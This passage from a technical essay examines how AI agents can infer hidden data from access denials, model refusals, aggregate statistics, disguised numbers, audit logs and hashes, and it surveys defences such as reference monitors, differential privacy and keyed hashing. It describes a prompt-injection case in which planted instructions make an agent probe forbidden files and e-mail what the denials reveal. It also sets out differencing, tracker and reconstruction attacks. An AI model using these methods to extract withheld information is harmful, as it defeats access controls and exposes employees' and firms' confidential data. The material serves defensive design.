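Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, applies this concern to agents. The paper considers an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads. The instructions make the agent attempt a forbidden action, draw a conclusion from the denial, and send that conclusion out through a permitted tool. Chinaei's definition has four conditions:

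1. The system denies an action.
2. The agent later takes an action with a visible effect, such as sending an e-mail.
3. No data returned by a successful tool call connects the two actions.
4. The later action would have been different if the agent had not attempted the first one or had not seen the denial.

In Chinaei's main example, an agent tries to read a protected system file, gets "permission denied" instead of "file not found", and then sends an e-mail saying that the file exists. An attacker can also have the agent try many files and send out the pattern of denials, or use a calculator to turn a denial into a number that looks harmless in a message.

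Systems that track returned data, such as FIDES, miss this leak because a denied call returns no data to label. The e-mail contains only words the agent composed itself. This is an implicit flow in which the branch occurs in the model's reasoning, which the harness can't track.

Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor, sits between the agent and its tools and records how calls and results depend on one another. It also records each denial and links it to the agent's next call, because the denial may have influenced that call. If the monitor can trace a call back to a denial through these links, it blocks the call. Chinaei acknowledges that this can block harmless calls and miss an agent that waits several steps before using what it learned from a denial.

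The monitor limits what an agent passes on, but it acts after the agent has seen the denial. It therefore gives no protection when the organisation wants to withhold the information from the agent itself.

Chinaei tested the monitor on only three handmade attack scenarios, and only one involved a denial. The monitor blocked all three, while a deliberately minimal baseline, which checked whether values had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none. The baseline did not reproduce FIDES or any other complete system. Chinaei reports no large-scale tests with live models and no false alarm rate, so the results show that the mechanism can work as designed but not how often agents leak information this way.

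The denial scenario also doesn't contain a real leak about the file. The monitor refused the request before it reached the file system, because the file's path matched a list of protected paths, so it would have refused even if the file did not exist. By the standard of Kenthapadi and colleagues, the refusal revealed nothing about the data, and an e-mail saying that the file exists would have been a guess. A real leak requires a refusal that depends on the data, such as the "permission denied" message in Chinaei's main example.

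### Refusals by language models

A language model that holds a secret can also leak information by refusing. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (November 2026), Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini instructed three models to protect a random code, then compared how the models handled text with and without a short part of the code.

The last column below gives the chance that an observer could tell from one reply whether part of the secret was present, assuming that presence and absence were equally likely beforehand and that the measured refusal rates are exact.

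| Model | Refusals with part of the secret | Refusals without it | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 75% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |

For the first two models, a refusal was strong evidence that the text contained part of the secret, but a normal reply was only weak evidence that it did not. Refusals also depended on a fairly exact match. When the researchers changed a capital letter in the fragment to lower case, DeepSeek stopped refusing and MiMo refused only three times in 20. MiMo sometimes explained that the text overlapped with something confidential.

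The experiment used one code and one fragment of it, and 20 trials without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14%. Serpa and colleagues describe the result as an observed case, not a systematic study. Direct disclosure was a much larger problem. In the main part of their study, persistent questioning extracted the complete code from 296 of 363 models.

An agent could infer a withheld value if it can question a second model that has access to it. A filter on the agent's output can also reveal the value. If the filter rejects any draft that contains a hidden salary band, and the agent sees the rejection, the agent can test bands one at a time by writing each in a draft. If the filter silently removed the band instead, the agent could still learn it by rereading the draft to see what was missing.

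### Uniform errors and their cost

To hide whether a record exists, a service must return the same status code and text for a forbidden record as for a missing one. Sahin and colleagues note that it can use either 403 or 404, as long as it always uses the same one for users without access. The service must be equally consistent when the agent tries to change, delete or create a record. It also has to do similar work in each case so that response times don't reveal the difference.

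Merging errors helps even when some differences must remain, because it leaves the agent fewer outcomes to tell apart. A yes/no tool that can also refuse has three outcomes, so one call can leak up to 1.58 bits instead of 1. If the tool has four different error messages instead of a single refusal, it has six outcomes and can leak up to 2.58 bits.

Vague errors make problems harder to fix. Sahin and colleagues give the example of a service that tells users to log in when they are already logged in but lack permission. The users may think their passwords have expired and waste time with technical support. Somebody who gets "not found" for a forbidden record may look for a typing mistake instead of asking for access. The service can log the real reason for its staff, but this helps only if the agent can't read the log.

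An agent can make worse mistakes than a confused user because it may act on a misleading error message. If it gets "not found" for an employee file that exists, it might create a duplicate or tell the user that the employee has no file. A message such as "no record available to you under this number" is true whether the file is missing or withheld, and gives the agent less reason to conclude that the file doesn't exist.

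The tool can explain most errors in full, such as a mistyped date, a missing field or an exceeded call limit, because they depend only on what the agent sent. Only errors that depend on withheld data have to be uniform. To identify them, a developer can apply the test from simulatable auditing to each message and ask whether the tool could have produced it without that data.

Sometimes the agent needs to know whether a request was accepted or rejected to do its task. If the bonus tool rejects amounts above the limit for an employee's hidden band, the agent has to know whether the bonus went through. The designer can choose to let rejections reveal some information about the band and limit the number of attempts. Alternatively, the tool can answer "submitted for review" every time and leave the decision to the personnel office. The agent then learns nothing about the band from the reply, but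 it can't tell the user whether the employee will get the bonus.

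## Checking totals, disguised numbers and other derived values

A payroll total, an average or a disguised price is useful only if it depends on the hidden values, whereas a developer can usually make an error message uninformative with little effort. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer say that statistics contain "small vestiges of the data used to compute them". An agent that collects enough of these statistics may be able to recover an individual hidden value.

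### Two totals and one salary

Suppose the personnel office withholds these five salaries from the agent but lets it request the total for any group.

| Employee | Hidden salary |
|---|---|
| Ana | 52,000 |
| Ben | 61,000 |
| Carla | 48,000 |
| Dev | 75,000 |
| Eva | 58,000 |

The five salaries total 294,000, or 219,000 without Dev's. The difference, 75,000, is Dev's salary. Neither total reveals anyone's salary by itself, but an agent with both totals can work out Dev's if it knows who belongs to each group. This method is called differencing.

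The agent may not have to choose the groups. If it receives the payroll total every month and Dev leaves in June, the drop from one month to the next is Dev's salary. Averages work just as well, because the agent can multiply them by the headcount.

A common safeguard is to refuse totals for very small groups. If the minimum is two people, the agent can't ask for Dev's figure alone. It can still ask for the totals for Ana, Ben and Dev (188,000) and for Ana and Ben (113,000), and the difference is again Dev's 75,000.

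### Trackers

In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that minimum group sizes almost always fail in this way. They considered a database of *n* people that reports totals for groups defined by characteristics, such as "women in the statistics department". The database refuses to report totals for groups of fewer than *k* people. It also refuses groups of more than *n* − *k*, because an observer could subtract a large group's total from the total for everybody to get the total for the few people left out.

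In their example, a college has 12 employees and *k* is 2. The observer knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor and wants to know Dodd's salary. The database refuses to answer for a group of one, so the observer asks for the total salaries of two larger groups. The five women earn $90,000, and the four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. The second group is an individual tracker, a permitted group that lets the observer isolate one person.

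A general tracker works for everybody in the database. Any group with at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* people will do, such as the college's seven men. The observer makes four permitted requests:

| Group | Total salaries |
|---|---|
| Men | $104,000 |
| Women | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | $90,000 |

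The first two totals add up to $194,000, the payroll for the whole college. The last two add up to $209,000, because they count Dodd twice and everyone else once. The $15,000 difference is Dodd's salary. To find another person's salary, the observer changes only the description added to the last two groups.

Raising the minimum group size, *k*, doesn't help much. General trackers can exist until *k* reaches a quarter of the database, and a similar method with two overlapping groups works up to a third. If *k* is higher still, the database answers only for groups containing between a third and two thirds of its records, which makes it nearly useless for statistics. Denning and colleagues say individual trackers usually exist even then.

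Trackers are also easy to find. Schlörer, who devised the individual tracker, found that ten characteristics were enough to distinguish 98% of the records in a medical database. Someone who knows ten characteristics of a person can find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries. Guessing is often enough to find a general tracker.

These attacks depend on the observer being able to choose the groups. An agent can do this with a flexible query tool, but not with a fixed report for each department. Denning and colleagues suggest dividing the database into fixed blocks and answering queries only about whole blocks, so that subtracting one answer from another can't isolate anything smaller than a block. In the payroll tool, this would mean always reporting on the same teams and updating their membership in the reports only after several people have joined or left.

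The tool could also keep a record of past requests and refuse any that would let an agent work out a salary by subtracting one total from another. For exact totals, it can decide which requests to refuse from the lists of group members alone, so the refusals don't depend on the salaries. But if several agents can share answers, the tool has to check their requests together.

### How much noise reconstruction can tolerate

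Another option is to make every answer slightly wrong. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim showed how much error this takes. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two attacks behind the 2003 result.

Suppose each of 100 employees either has a disciplinary file or doesn't, and the observer knows enough about them to define groups. The observer can ask how many people in any group have a file, and each answer may be wrong by up to 5. In the first attack, the observer asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of 100 yes/no values that matches every answer to within 5.

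Any list that passes is wrong about at most 20 people. If a list had 21 mistakes, at least 11 would be of the same kind, for example people who have a file but are listed as having none. For a group of just those 11 people, the true count is 11 and the list's count is 0. No answer can be within 5 of both, so the observer would already have rejected the list.

If there are *n* people and every answer is within α*n* of the truth, the observer recovers all but 4α*n* of the secrets. So even if answers are off by as much as 5% of *n*, it recovers 80% of the secrets. But this takes 2ⁿ questions, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 people.

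The second attack needs far fewer questions, roughly in proportion to *n*, each about a random group. The observer uses linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of constraints, to find values that fit the answers. This works only if the errors in the answers are well below √*n*, which is 100 for 10,000 people (1% of the database) and 1,000 for a million (0.1%). Within that range, the number of people whose secrets the observer gets wrong grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts that number to about a quarter.

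Later researchers extended both attacks. The observer can recover whole numbers, such as salary bands, as well as yes/no values. An efficient attack still works when a quarter of the answers are badly wrong. Many ordinary questions about combinations of characteristics work as well as questions about random groups. Some types of question are safer, including histograms, which count the people in each of several separate categories.

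Adding enough noise to prevent reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that answers from a random half of its records. No observer can reconstruct 75% of the secrets, because half of them have no effect on the answers. But the answers can reveal everything about the people in the chosen half.

### Reconstructing the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau tested the theory on its own publications. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, many of them for individual census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau reports on. To protect confidentiality, the Bureau had swapped some households' records between places before calculating the tables.

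In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild individual records containing block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. No single table contained that person's whole record, but one gave the race as White, another gave the sex and age as male and 25 to 29, and a third showed that he was not Hispanic.

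For larger blocks, the researchers treated every published number as an equation and used software to find a set of records that satisfied all of them. Two tables gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups in every block, so only each person's race, ethnicity and exact age within the wider age groups remained uncertain.

They also calculated how much two valid reconstructions of the same block could differ. When ages were grouped, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one valid reconstruction. An outsider can verify this without any confidential data. Across the country, no other valid reconstruction could differ on more than 20.1% of the records. Adding tables reduced the uncertainty, and the last two brought 14.3 million more people into blocks with only one valid reconstruction.

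Reconstructed records have no names, so the researchers matched them to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, once using commercial data from around 2010 and once using accurate details from the census itself. The table shows how often a proposed match was correct, including the person's race and ethnicity. The last two rows come from simple guesses based on who else lives in the block.

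| Source of race and ethnicity | Commercial lists | Accurate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| The commonest combination in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| A random guess in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 66.3% |

Nationally, reconstruction did little or no better than guessing. Several critics had made this objection to earlier versions of the results, and Abowd and colleagues accept it for the population as a whole, but they argue that the average is the wrong test. In a block where almost everybody is White, a guess that a resident is White will usually be right. It would be just as accurate if that resident had never answered the census, so it reveals something about the neighbourhood without exposing anyone's answers.

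They therefore looked at people who were the only ones of their sex and age group in their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common combination, so that guessing this combination would always be wrong. In blocks with a unique solution, an observer could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

That comparison fairly tests whether the tables expose individual answers, but the group covers only about 1% of the population, and the researchers chose it because simple guesses fail there. The 95% figure therefore doesn't describe the risk to a typical resident. The payroll equivalent would be the one highly paid employee in a junior team, whose salary couldn't be guessed from the team average.

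Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, separately objected that finding one reconstruction proves little, because many can fit the same tables and each may assign different identities. The uniqueness calculation rules this out for the 97 million people in blocks with only one solution, but the objection still has some force elsewhere. Even a unique solution reproduces the Bureau's file after swapping, which differs from what some households reported.

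### Permitted answers that depend on a hidden value

An agent can also learn a hidden value from answers that contain only data it is allowed to see. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. Alice's agent asks for Alice's salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's salary otherwise. Both replies are permitted, but which one the agent receives shows whether Charlie earns more than 100,000.

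This implicit flow leaks at most one bit per reply, like a yes/no answer in FIDES, but an agent that can vary the threshold could narrow down Charlie's salary step by step.

Ordinary database features can cause the same problem. If a tool hides the salary column but lets the agent filter or sort by it, the agent can tell from the returned names who earns above a threshold or who earns more than whom.

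AgentCrypt, a system for agents that exchange sensitive data, prevents the leak by giving each result the restrictions of every input that contributed to it. It encrypts the reply so that only someone entitled to all three salaries can read it. The restrictions must cover all three every time, because listing only Charlie's salary and the one returned would show which branch the program took.

Applied strictly, this rule would also block a department average for anyone who can't see every salary in the department. AgentCrypt therefore lets designers approve particular tools, such as one that calculates averages, and loosen the restrictions on their results. Each exception needs its own check, because an agent that can choose the groups for an averaging tool can use differencing.

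Karthikeyan and colleagues tested AgentCrypt in 914 scenarios. The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of them, and the system preserved privacy in all 914, even when an agent made a mistake. AgentCrypt keeps the underlying data from the agent that requests a result, but in the standard version, the agent that calculates the result can still read the data.

### Four ways to disguise a price

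Some tasks need substitute numbers that behave like the real ones. A shop owner who asks a cloud model how to price a jacket may want to hide the price and the unit cost, since together they reveal the profit margin. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of disguising such numbers before they leave the firm. The software that disguises them keeps what it needs to interpret the model's answer.

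- **Shared scaling** multiplies every amount of money in the prompt by the same secret number, between 0.1 and 10.
- **Per-field scaling** uses a different secret number for each amount.
- **Order-preserving substitution** replaces the amounts with others in the same order, so the largest stays the largest. The study's version uses a secret curve drawn over a fixed public scale.
- **Prεεmpt**, a published tool, replaces each amount with a random one that is likely to be near it. A setting called ε controls the noise, and a smaller ε means more noise.

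The table shows how each method disguised one jacket in the study.

| Disguise | Price shown | Unit cost shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.03 | 90.01 |
| Shared scaling | 195.47 | 169.13 |
| Per-field scaling | 195.47 | 31.18 |
| Order-preserving substitution | 4,509.19 | 4,416.86 |
| Prεεmpt, ε = 1 | 298 | 81 |

If the margin is the secret, multiplying the price and the cost by the same number does not hide it. The margin is the price minus the cost, divided by the price, so the multiplier cancels out. In this example, the margin is 13.5% before and after scaling.

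Real firms rarely publish their costs, so Li and colleagues generated 300 synthetic firms in six sectors, including bakeries and machine shops. They based typical margins on US tax statistics and industry data, and made assumptions about prices and how much they vary. The observer was a statistical program in the position of the cloud provider. It was given the typical prices and margins for each kind of product and the method behind each disguise, but not the secrets the disguise used.

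A guess at a margin counted as correct if it was within 5 percentage points, and a guess at a unit cost if it was within 10%. Guesses made from a single prompt without the disguised numbers were correct for 28.1% of margins. With the disguised numbers, the main attacker stayed close to that rate, at 27.5% to 32.5%, for every disguise except shared scaling. A designer who tested one prompt at a time might reasonably have approved those disguises.

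### One question and sixteen

Firms often ask about the same products repeatedly. In the next test, each of 60 firms asked 16 questions involving the same product, whose price and cost didn't change. The disguises used a new secret for every question. The observer could link the questions because they came from the same account, and it knew which number belonged to which product. Without the numbers, it would have guessed 20.0% of margins and 15.0% of unit costs correctly.

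| Disguise, with fresh secrets | Correct margins, 1 question | Correct margins, 16 questions | Correct unit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | 100% | 100% | Up from 27.8% to 68.9% |
| Per-field scaling | 17.8% | 33.9% | Up from 18.9% to 57.2% |
| Order-preserving substitution | 25.0% | 59.4% | 20.6% to 26.7%, possibly by chance |
| Prεεmpt, ε = 2 | 18.9% | 51.1% | Up 23.9 points |

With more noise, Prεεmpt leaked less. At ε = 0.5, the share of correct margins rose by 8.3 points over the 16 questions.

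Much of the leakage came from changing the secret frequently, which is usually good practice. Comparing fresh and reused secrets for order-preserving substitution required a stronger observer that considered all the products in a prompt together. The original observer looked at a single product, so it would have learned nothing new from repeated prompts, and reuse would automatically have looked safe. The stronger observer's success with margins rose by 30.0 points with fresh secrets, from 23.9% to 53.9%, but by only 0.6 points with one reused secret.

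For example, if scaling shows the jacket's price as 195.47, the true price must be between 19.55 and 1,954.70, because the secret multiplier is between 0.1 and 10. Suppose the next question uses a new multiplier and shows the price as 900. The true price must then be at least 90. If a third question, with another new multiplier, shows it as 15, the true price can't be above 150. Together, the three disguised prices narrow the range to 90–150. If the multiplier had been reused, the observer would have seen 195.47 all three times and learned nothing after the first.

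Li and colleagues calculate how quickly this happens. For multipliers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average width of the remaining range, measured in natural logarithms, is

2 ln(100) / (*n* + 1)

after *n* questions. This falls from 4.61 after one question, a factor of 100 between the lowest and highest possible price, to 0.54 after 16, a factor of about 1.7. The observer can then use its knowledge of typical prices to choose within that range.

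Order-preserving substitution leaked for a related reason. In the study's version, each new curve gave the observer another noisy reading of where the price sat on the fixed scale, and the observer could combine these readings. An order-preserving scheme could avoid this by using replacement numbers that depend only on rank. Any number of questions would then reveal only the order, though the order can still be sensitive, for example if it shows which customer pays most.

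Prεεmpt's noise averages out over repeated questions. Prεεmpt also sets the range of possible outputs based on the true value. For example, it can show 99 as 2 but never 100 as 2, so an output of 2 rules out a true value of 100.

### What a reused secret protects

Li and colleagues prove that when one secret is reused, a series of questions can reveal no more than one exact view of all the disguised numbers together. The proof assumes that the true values stay the same and don't affect which numbers appear in each question. One exact view can still reveal too much, as with the margins under shared scaling. A more precise attack on a reused order-preserving curve gained 5.6 points over 16 questions, and the uncertainty in that estimate allows for a gain of up to about 14 points.

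An observer who knows one true value may also be able to work out a reused secret. For example, the jacket's true price may be on the shop's website. Under shared scaling, dividing the disguised price, 195.47, by the true price, 104.03, gives the multiplier, 1.879. Dividing the disguised cost by that multiplier gives the true cost, 90.01. The study's results don't cover this case, because its observer knew only typical values for each kind of product. Business agents, however, will often have true values from a public price list or an old invoice in the same prompt.

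The results held for a second set of synthetic firms and when prices drifted by up to 5% between questions, except for Prεεmpt at its noisiest setting. Adding a language model to read the text around the numbers improved the attack by at most 2.5 points. The synthetic prompts contained few useful clues, so this is weak evidence of how much a real prompt would reveal.

The researchers also tested no real firms, and the order-preserving version was their own reconstruction of a published idea. Their attacker was a program built for this calculation. An AI agent that sees the same disguised numbers has the same information, but the study doesn't show that it would combine them or [plan](#) further questions to learn more.

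### Differential privacy

Fixed rules about group sizes or disguises leave a designer to guess how many answers are safe. Differential privacy limits what all the answers together can reveal about one person. It applies to a randomised tool *M* and any two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record. The tool is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *O*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*].

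Changing one person's record can therefore change the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε. For ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.11, and for ε = 1 it is about 2.72. The guarantee holds even if the observer knows every other record.

A standard way to achieve this is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors more likely than large ones. Changing one record changes a count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.2, the count is off by 5 people on average.

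The privacy losses from separate answers add up, which researchers call composition. If each of *n* answers is ε-differentially private, the whole series is *n*ε-differentially private. A designer can therefore set a total privacy budget and subtract each answer's ε from it. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Dev has a disciplinary file, and each answer about the number of files has an ε of 0.2. The table gives the highest probability the agent could then assign to Dev having a file.

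| Answers | Total ε | Highest possible probability that Dev has a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 25 | 5 | 99.3% |

If the designer sets a budget of 1, the agent can get five answers with an average error of 5 people. If it needs fifty answers, each can use only 0.02 of the budget, and the average error rises to 50 people. More refined accounting can allow more answers from the same budget in a long series, if the designer accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

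When the budget runs out, the tool has to stop giving new answers. This refusal depends only on how many questions the agent has asked, so it reveals nothing about the data. The tool can still repeat a stored answer without using more of the budget, because the agent has already seen it. Drawing new noise for the same question would use more, for the same reason that fresh secrets leaked in the pricing study. The budget also has to cover every session and every agent that can share its answers, or the agent could get a new budget by restarting.

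The guarantee covers individual records, so it doesn't hide facts about a group. Abowd and colleagues mention Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in the 2020 census. Anyone can use that figure to guess a resident's race, even if the resident didn't take part in the census. Similarly, an accurate pay statistic may help an agent guess a new employee's salary. A company that wants to hide its overall margin needs a different protection, since the margin isn't one person's record.

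An implementation can also fail to provide the guarantee its name implies. Prεεmpt uses a version of differential privacy to disguise numbers, but the way its released code sets the range breaks the guarantee at the boundaries between ranges. A defender has to check the code as well as the stated ε.

### The cost in accuracy

Noise distorts totals most for small groups. Suppose the payroll tool caps salaries at 100,000 and releases one total with ε = 1. Changing one salary can change the total by up to 100,000, so the noise must be about that large on average. The five-person payroll is only 294,000, so the noisy total is nearly useless. For 5,000 employees with the same average salary, the same noise is about 0.03% of the total.

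The 2020 US census used differential privacy, and the results became controversial. Columbia Gorge News reports that the noise tends to raise rural population counts and lower urban ones. A rule against publishing negative counts pushes small numbers up on average, which balanced random noise wouldn't do by itself. The newspaper quotes Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a policy group, who called the results "statistical fiction" that states had to use to draw political maps.

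In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned added noise in new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order's preferred method is coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or using ranges. Agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, and responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Census Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the data available for small areas and groups.

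Many researchers oppose the ban. PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), issued by the Population Association of America with four other data organisations, predicts that the ban will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. Dwork (2026), a pioneer of differential privacy, objected in a post that other leading researchers cosigned. Abowd and colleagues had compared the 2020 system with stronger swapping and with withholding figures, and concluded that each alternative either failed to protect confidentiality or damaged the data used for redistricting too much. Most of them had worked for the Bureau, so they were assessing a system their own employer had chosen.

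The Data Foundation's *Accuracy Access and Confidentiality* recounts a panel with census leaders, which described a trade-off between accuracy, the amount of data available and confidentiality. The leaders still considered it unacceptable for anyone to reconstruct individual responses.

The payroll shows why coarsening alone may not prevent that. If the tool rounds totals to the nearest 10,000, the agent sees 290,000 for all five employees and 220,000 without Dev, so Dev's salary is between 60,000 and 80,000. The agent also sees 190,000 for Ana, Ben and Dev and 110,000 for Ana and Ben, which puts Dev's salary between 70,000 and 90,000. Together, the four answers narrow it to between 70,000 and 80,000. A tool that rounds its answers therefore also needs to restrict which groups the agent can choose.

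## Checking logs and other audit metadata

A tool that limits which totals an agent may request has to keep a record of earlier requests. Organisations keep many similar records, such as who opened a file, when it last changed and which columns went into a figure. These records are meant for auditors, but an agent can often read them even when it can't read the data they describe. The table shows what the staffing agent could infer about hidden bands from six common kinds of record.

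| Record | Possible inference |
|---|---|
| Time of last change | If Dev's payroll record changed on the day promotions took effect, Dev's band probably rose |
| Row count | If a search of a four-person team for band 13 or higher returned four rows, the whole team is senior |
| Record identifiers | If that search returned Dev's employee number, Dev is senior |
| Sensitivity label | If only senior employees' records carry the label "restricted", the label shows who is senior |
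| Lineage (the columns and filters behind a result) | A filter such as "salary above 100,000" gives a minimum salary for everyone on the resulting list |
| Hash | The agent can compare it with the hashes of all 16 bands |

The agent can infer withheld information from the row count and the identifiers only if it knows what the search was for. A designer might therefore delete the search terms from the log and keep the rest.

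### Logs without search terms

Research on encrypted databases shows that a log can reveal information even if it omits the search terms. A company that stores encrypted data on another firm's server can hide both the data and the search terms, but that firm may still see which encrypted records the server returns (the access pattern) or how many (the volume). An agent would get the same information from a log that lists employee numbers or row counts.

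Most of these attacks use range queries, which return every record with a value between two limits, such as pay bands 5 to 9. If one query returns Ana and Ben but not Carla, and another returns Ben and Carla but not Ana, then Ben's band must lie between Ana's and Carla's. The agent still can't tell whether Ana or Carla earns more.

*Generic Attacks on Secure Outsourced Databases* (Kellaris, Kollios and colleagues, 2016) shows how an observer can recover the records' values as well as their order. The observer looks for the largest query result that leaves somebody out, because whoever is left out is at one end of the scale. It works out the position of that person's record from how often the record appears in results, and the position of every other record from how often it appears together with the first. Suppose Ana is in band 1. Of the 136 possible ranges of bands, nine include both Ana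 and an employee in band 8, and eight include both Ana and an employee in band 9. The observer needs thousands of queries to measure such a small difference.

The method assumes users choose every range equally often. With *N* possible values, the number of queries it needs grows as *N*⁴ log *N*, or as *N*² log *N* if every value occurs in at least one record. The observer also can't distinguish the true scale from its mirror image, in which band 3 becomes band 14, but an agent that knows one employee is senior could tell which is correct.

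The number of records each query returns can be enough to reconstruct the values. The observer estimates how many of the possible ranges return one record, two records and so on, then solves equations for the gaps between the values. The solution isn't always unique; with 11 possible values, for example, records at 1 and 6 produce the same counts as records at 3 and 10. But when Kellaris and colleagues tested both attacks on 6,786 databases of hospital data, such as ages and lengths of stay, both succeeded every time. The researchers generated the queries themselves so that every range was equally likely, as the attacks assume.

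Later attacks need far fewer queries. *Improved Reconstruction Attacks on Encrypted Data Using Range Query Leakage* (Lacharité, Minaud and Paterson, 2018) uses access patterns, while *Pump up the Volume* (Grubbs, Lacharité and colleagues, 2018) uses only the number of records each query returns. The table applies the published formulas to 125 possible ages and assumes that all ranges are equally likely to be queried. Its first figure ignores constant factors.

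| Attack | What the observer sees | Must every age occur? | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellaris and colleagues | Records or counts | No | 1.2 billion |
| Grubbs and colleagues | Counts | Yes, for full recovery | 75,000 |
| Lacharité and colleagues | Records | Yes | 830 |

The attack by Grubbs and colleagues works for any pattern of queries, as long as users request every range at least once. It performs well when the number of records exceeds about *N*²/2, which is 128 employees for the 16 salary bands. It recovers how many people have each value but not who they are.

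An observer who has those totals can then learn about individuals as they join the database. In a hospital database of about 20,000 records, Grubbs and colleagues could estimate a new patient's age to within 10 years after a median of 17 queries, and to within two years after 57. A company's new employees would be exposed in the same way.

An observer with prior knowledge also needs fewer queries. Lacharité and colleagues gave their observer a typical distribution of ages and each result's position in a list sorted by age. After 50 queries, the observer had estimated the ages of 55% of one hospital's patients to within five years.

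### Whether an agent meets the conditions

The staffing agent would probably know the number of bands and employees, but it is less likely to see thousands of range queries on the hidden column. Real users also don't choose ranges at random. A personnel office might search for "13 and above" every week and never for "4 to 9". *Practical Volume-Based Attacks on Encrypted Databases* (Poddar, 2020) criticises earlier volume attacks for relying on such unrealistic assumptions.

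In *All About That Data* (2022), Kamara, Kati and colleagues reimplemented 17 attacks on encrypted search and tested them on real-world data. The table gives their results for range queries. They describe their risk ratings as subjective.

| What the observer sees | Where attacks succeeded | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only | Nowhere | Very low |
| Counts, and which queries are repeats | Evenly distributed data | Medium |
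| How many records two queries share | Wide ranges and skewed values | Medium |
| Shared records, and the order of records | Most cases | High |

A defender should therefore worry more about record identifiers than about row counts, particularly if the agent also sees a list sorted by the hidden value. But row counts can also be risky. Grubbs and colleagues point out that SQL databases store the sizes of past results, so an agent that can read a database's internal tables might find a long history of these sizes in one place. Rounding the counts may not help, since *Database Reconstruction from Noisy Volumes* (2020) describes an attack that works with approximate counts.

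Write access could help an agent further. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Leakage*, studied queries that filter on several columns at once. They roughly halved the remaining squared error by adding a few records of their own to the database. An agent that can create test employees with known bands could use them as reference points in the same way.

An agent that can run range queries doesn't need these methods, because it knows the limits it set. Four well-chosen queries that return only a row count would identify one employee's band, just as four threshold questions did.

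### Why a hash may not hide a value

Audit logs use hashes to show whether a record has changed without storing its contents. Running a hash function backwards to recover the input is impractical.

Hashing a salary band doesn't protect it, because an agent that can run code can hash the numbers 1 to 16 and see which result matches. Hashing the whole payroll record may be no better. If the agent knows the record's format and the employee's name, job title and start date, only the band is missing, and there are still only 16 candidates to try.

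After a freedom of information request, Chris Whong published records of more than 173 million New York City taxi trips, including pick-up and drop-off places and times. The city had tried to anonymize the records by replacing the drivers' licence numbers and the taxis' identification numbers with hashes, but Vijay Pandurangan decoded them. According to FlowingData's *Lessons from improperly anonymized taxi logs* (2014), the first clue was a driver with an implausible number of trips, whose code was the hash of the character "0". That entry was a data error, but it revealed which hash function the city had used. Pandurangan could then decode the rest by hashing every valid number, and he linked the licence numbers to drivers' names.

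StatsChat's *Slightly too Open Data* (2014) explains that hash functions are designed to resist someone who knows nothing about the input, so they may not protect it from an observer who knows a lot about it. The same problem applies to phone numbers. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, used them as its example in 2024 when it warned companies not to treat hashed personal data as anonymous.

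### What a salt or a secret key changes

Schneier on Security's *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function* (2014) attributes the taxi failure to the lack of salt, a long random string added to each input before hashing. Salt does not stop an agent that can read it, because the agent can add the salt to each of the 16 bands and test them as before. The agent may be able to read the salt if it is kept beside the hash, as it usually is in systems that store passwords. One commenter on the post similarly argued that salt would only have slowed the attack on the taxi data.

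A secret key prevents this test, because the agent can't calculate the codes without it. But if the system uses the same key for everyone, employees in the same band get the same code. If the agent learns one employee's band, it then knows the band of everyone with that code. It can also guess that the most common code stands for the most common band. Lacharité and colleagues mention that this method, frequency analysis, works well against encryption that always gives equal values the same code.

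| How the system makes the code | Can the agent test all 16 bands? | Do equal bands look equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes, once for all employees | Yes |
| Salt for each record, visible to the agent | Yes, separately for each employee | No |
| One secret key for all records | No | Yes |
| Secret key and a new salt for each record | No | No |

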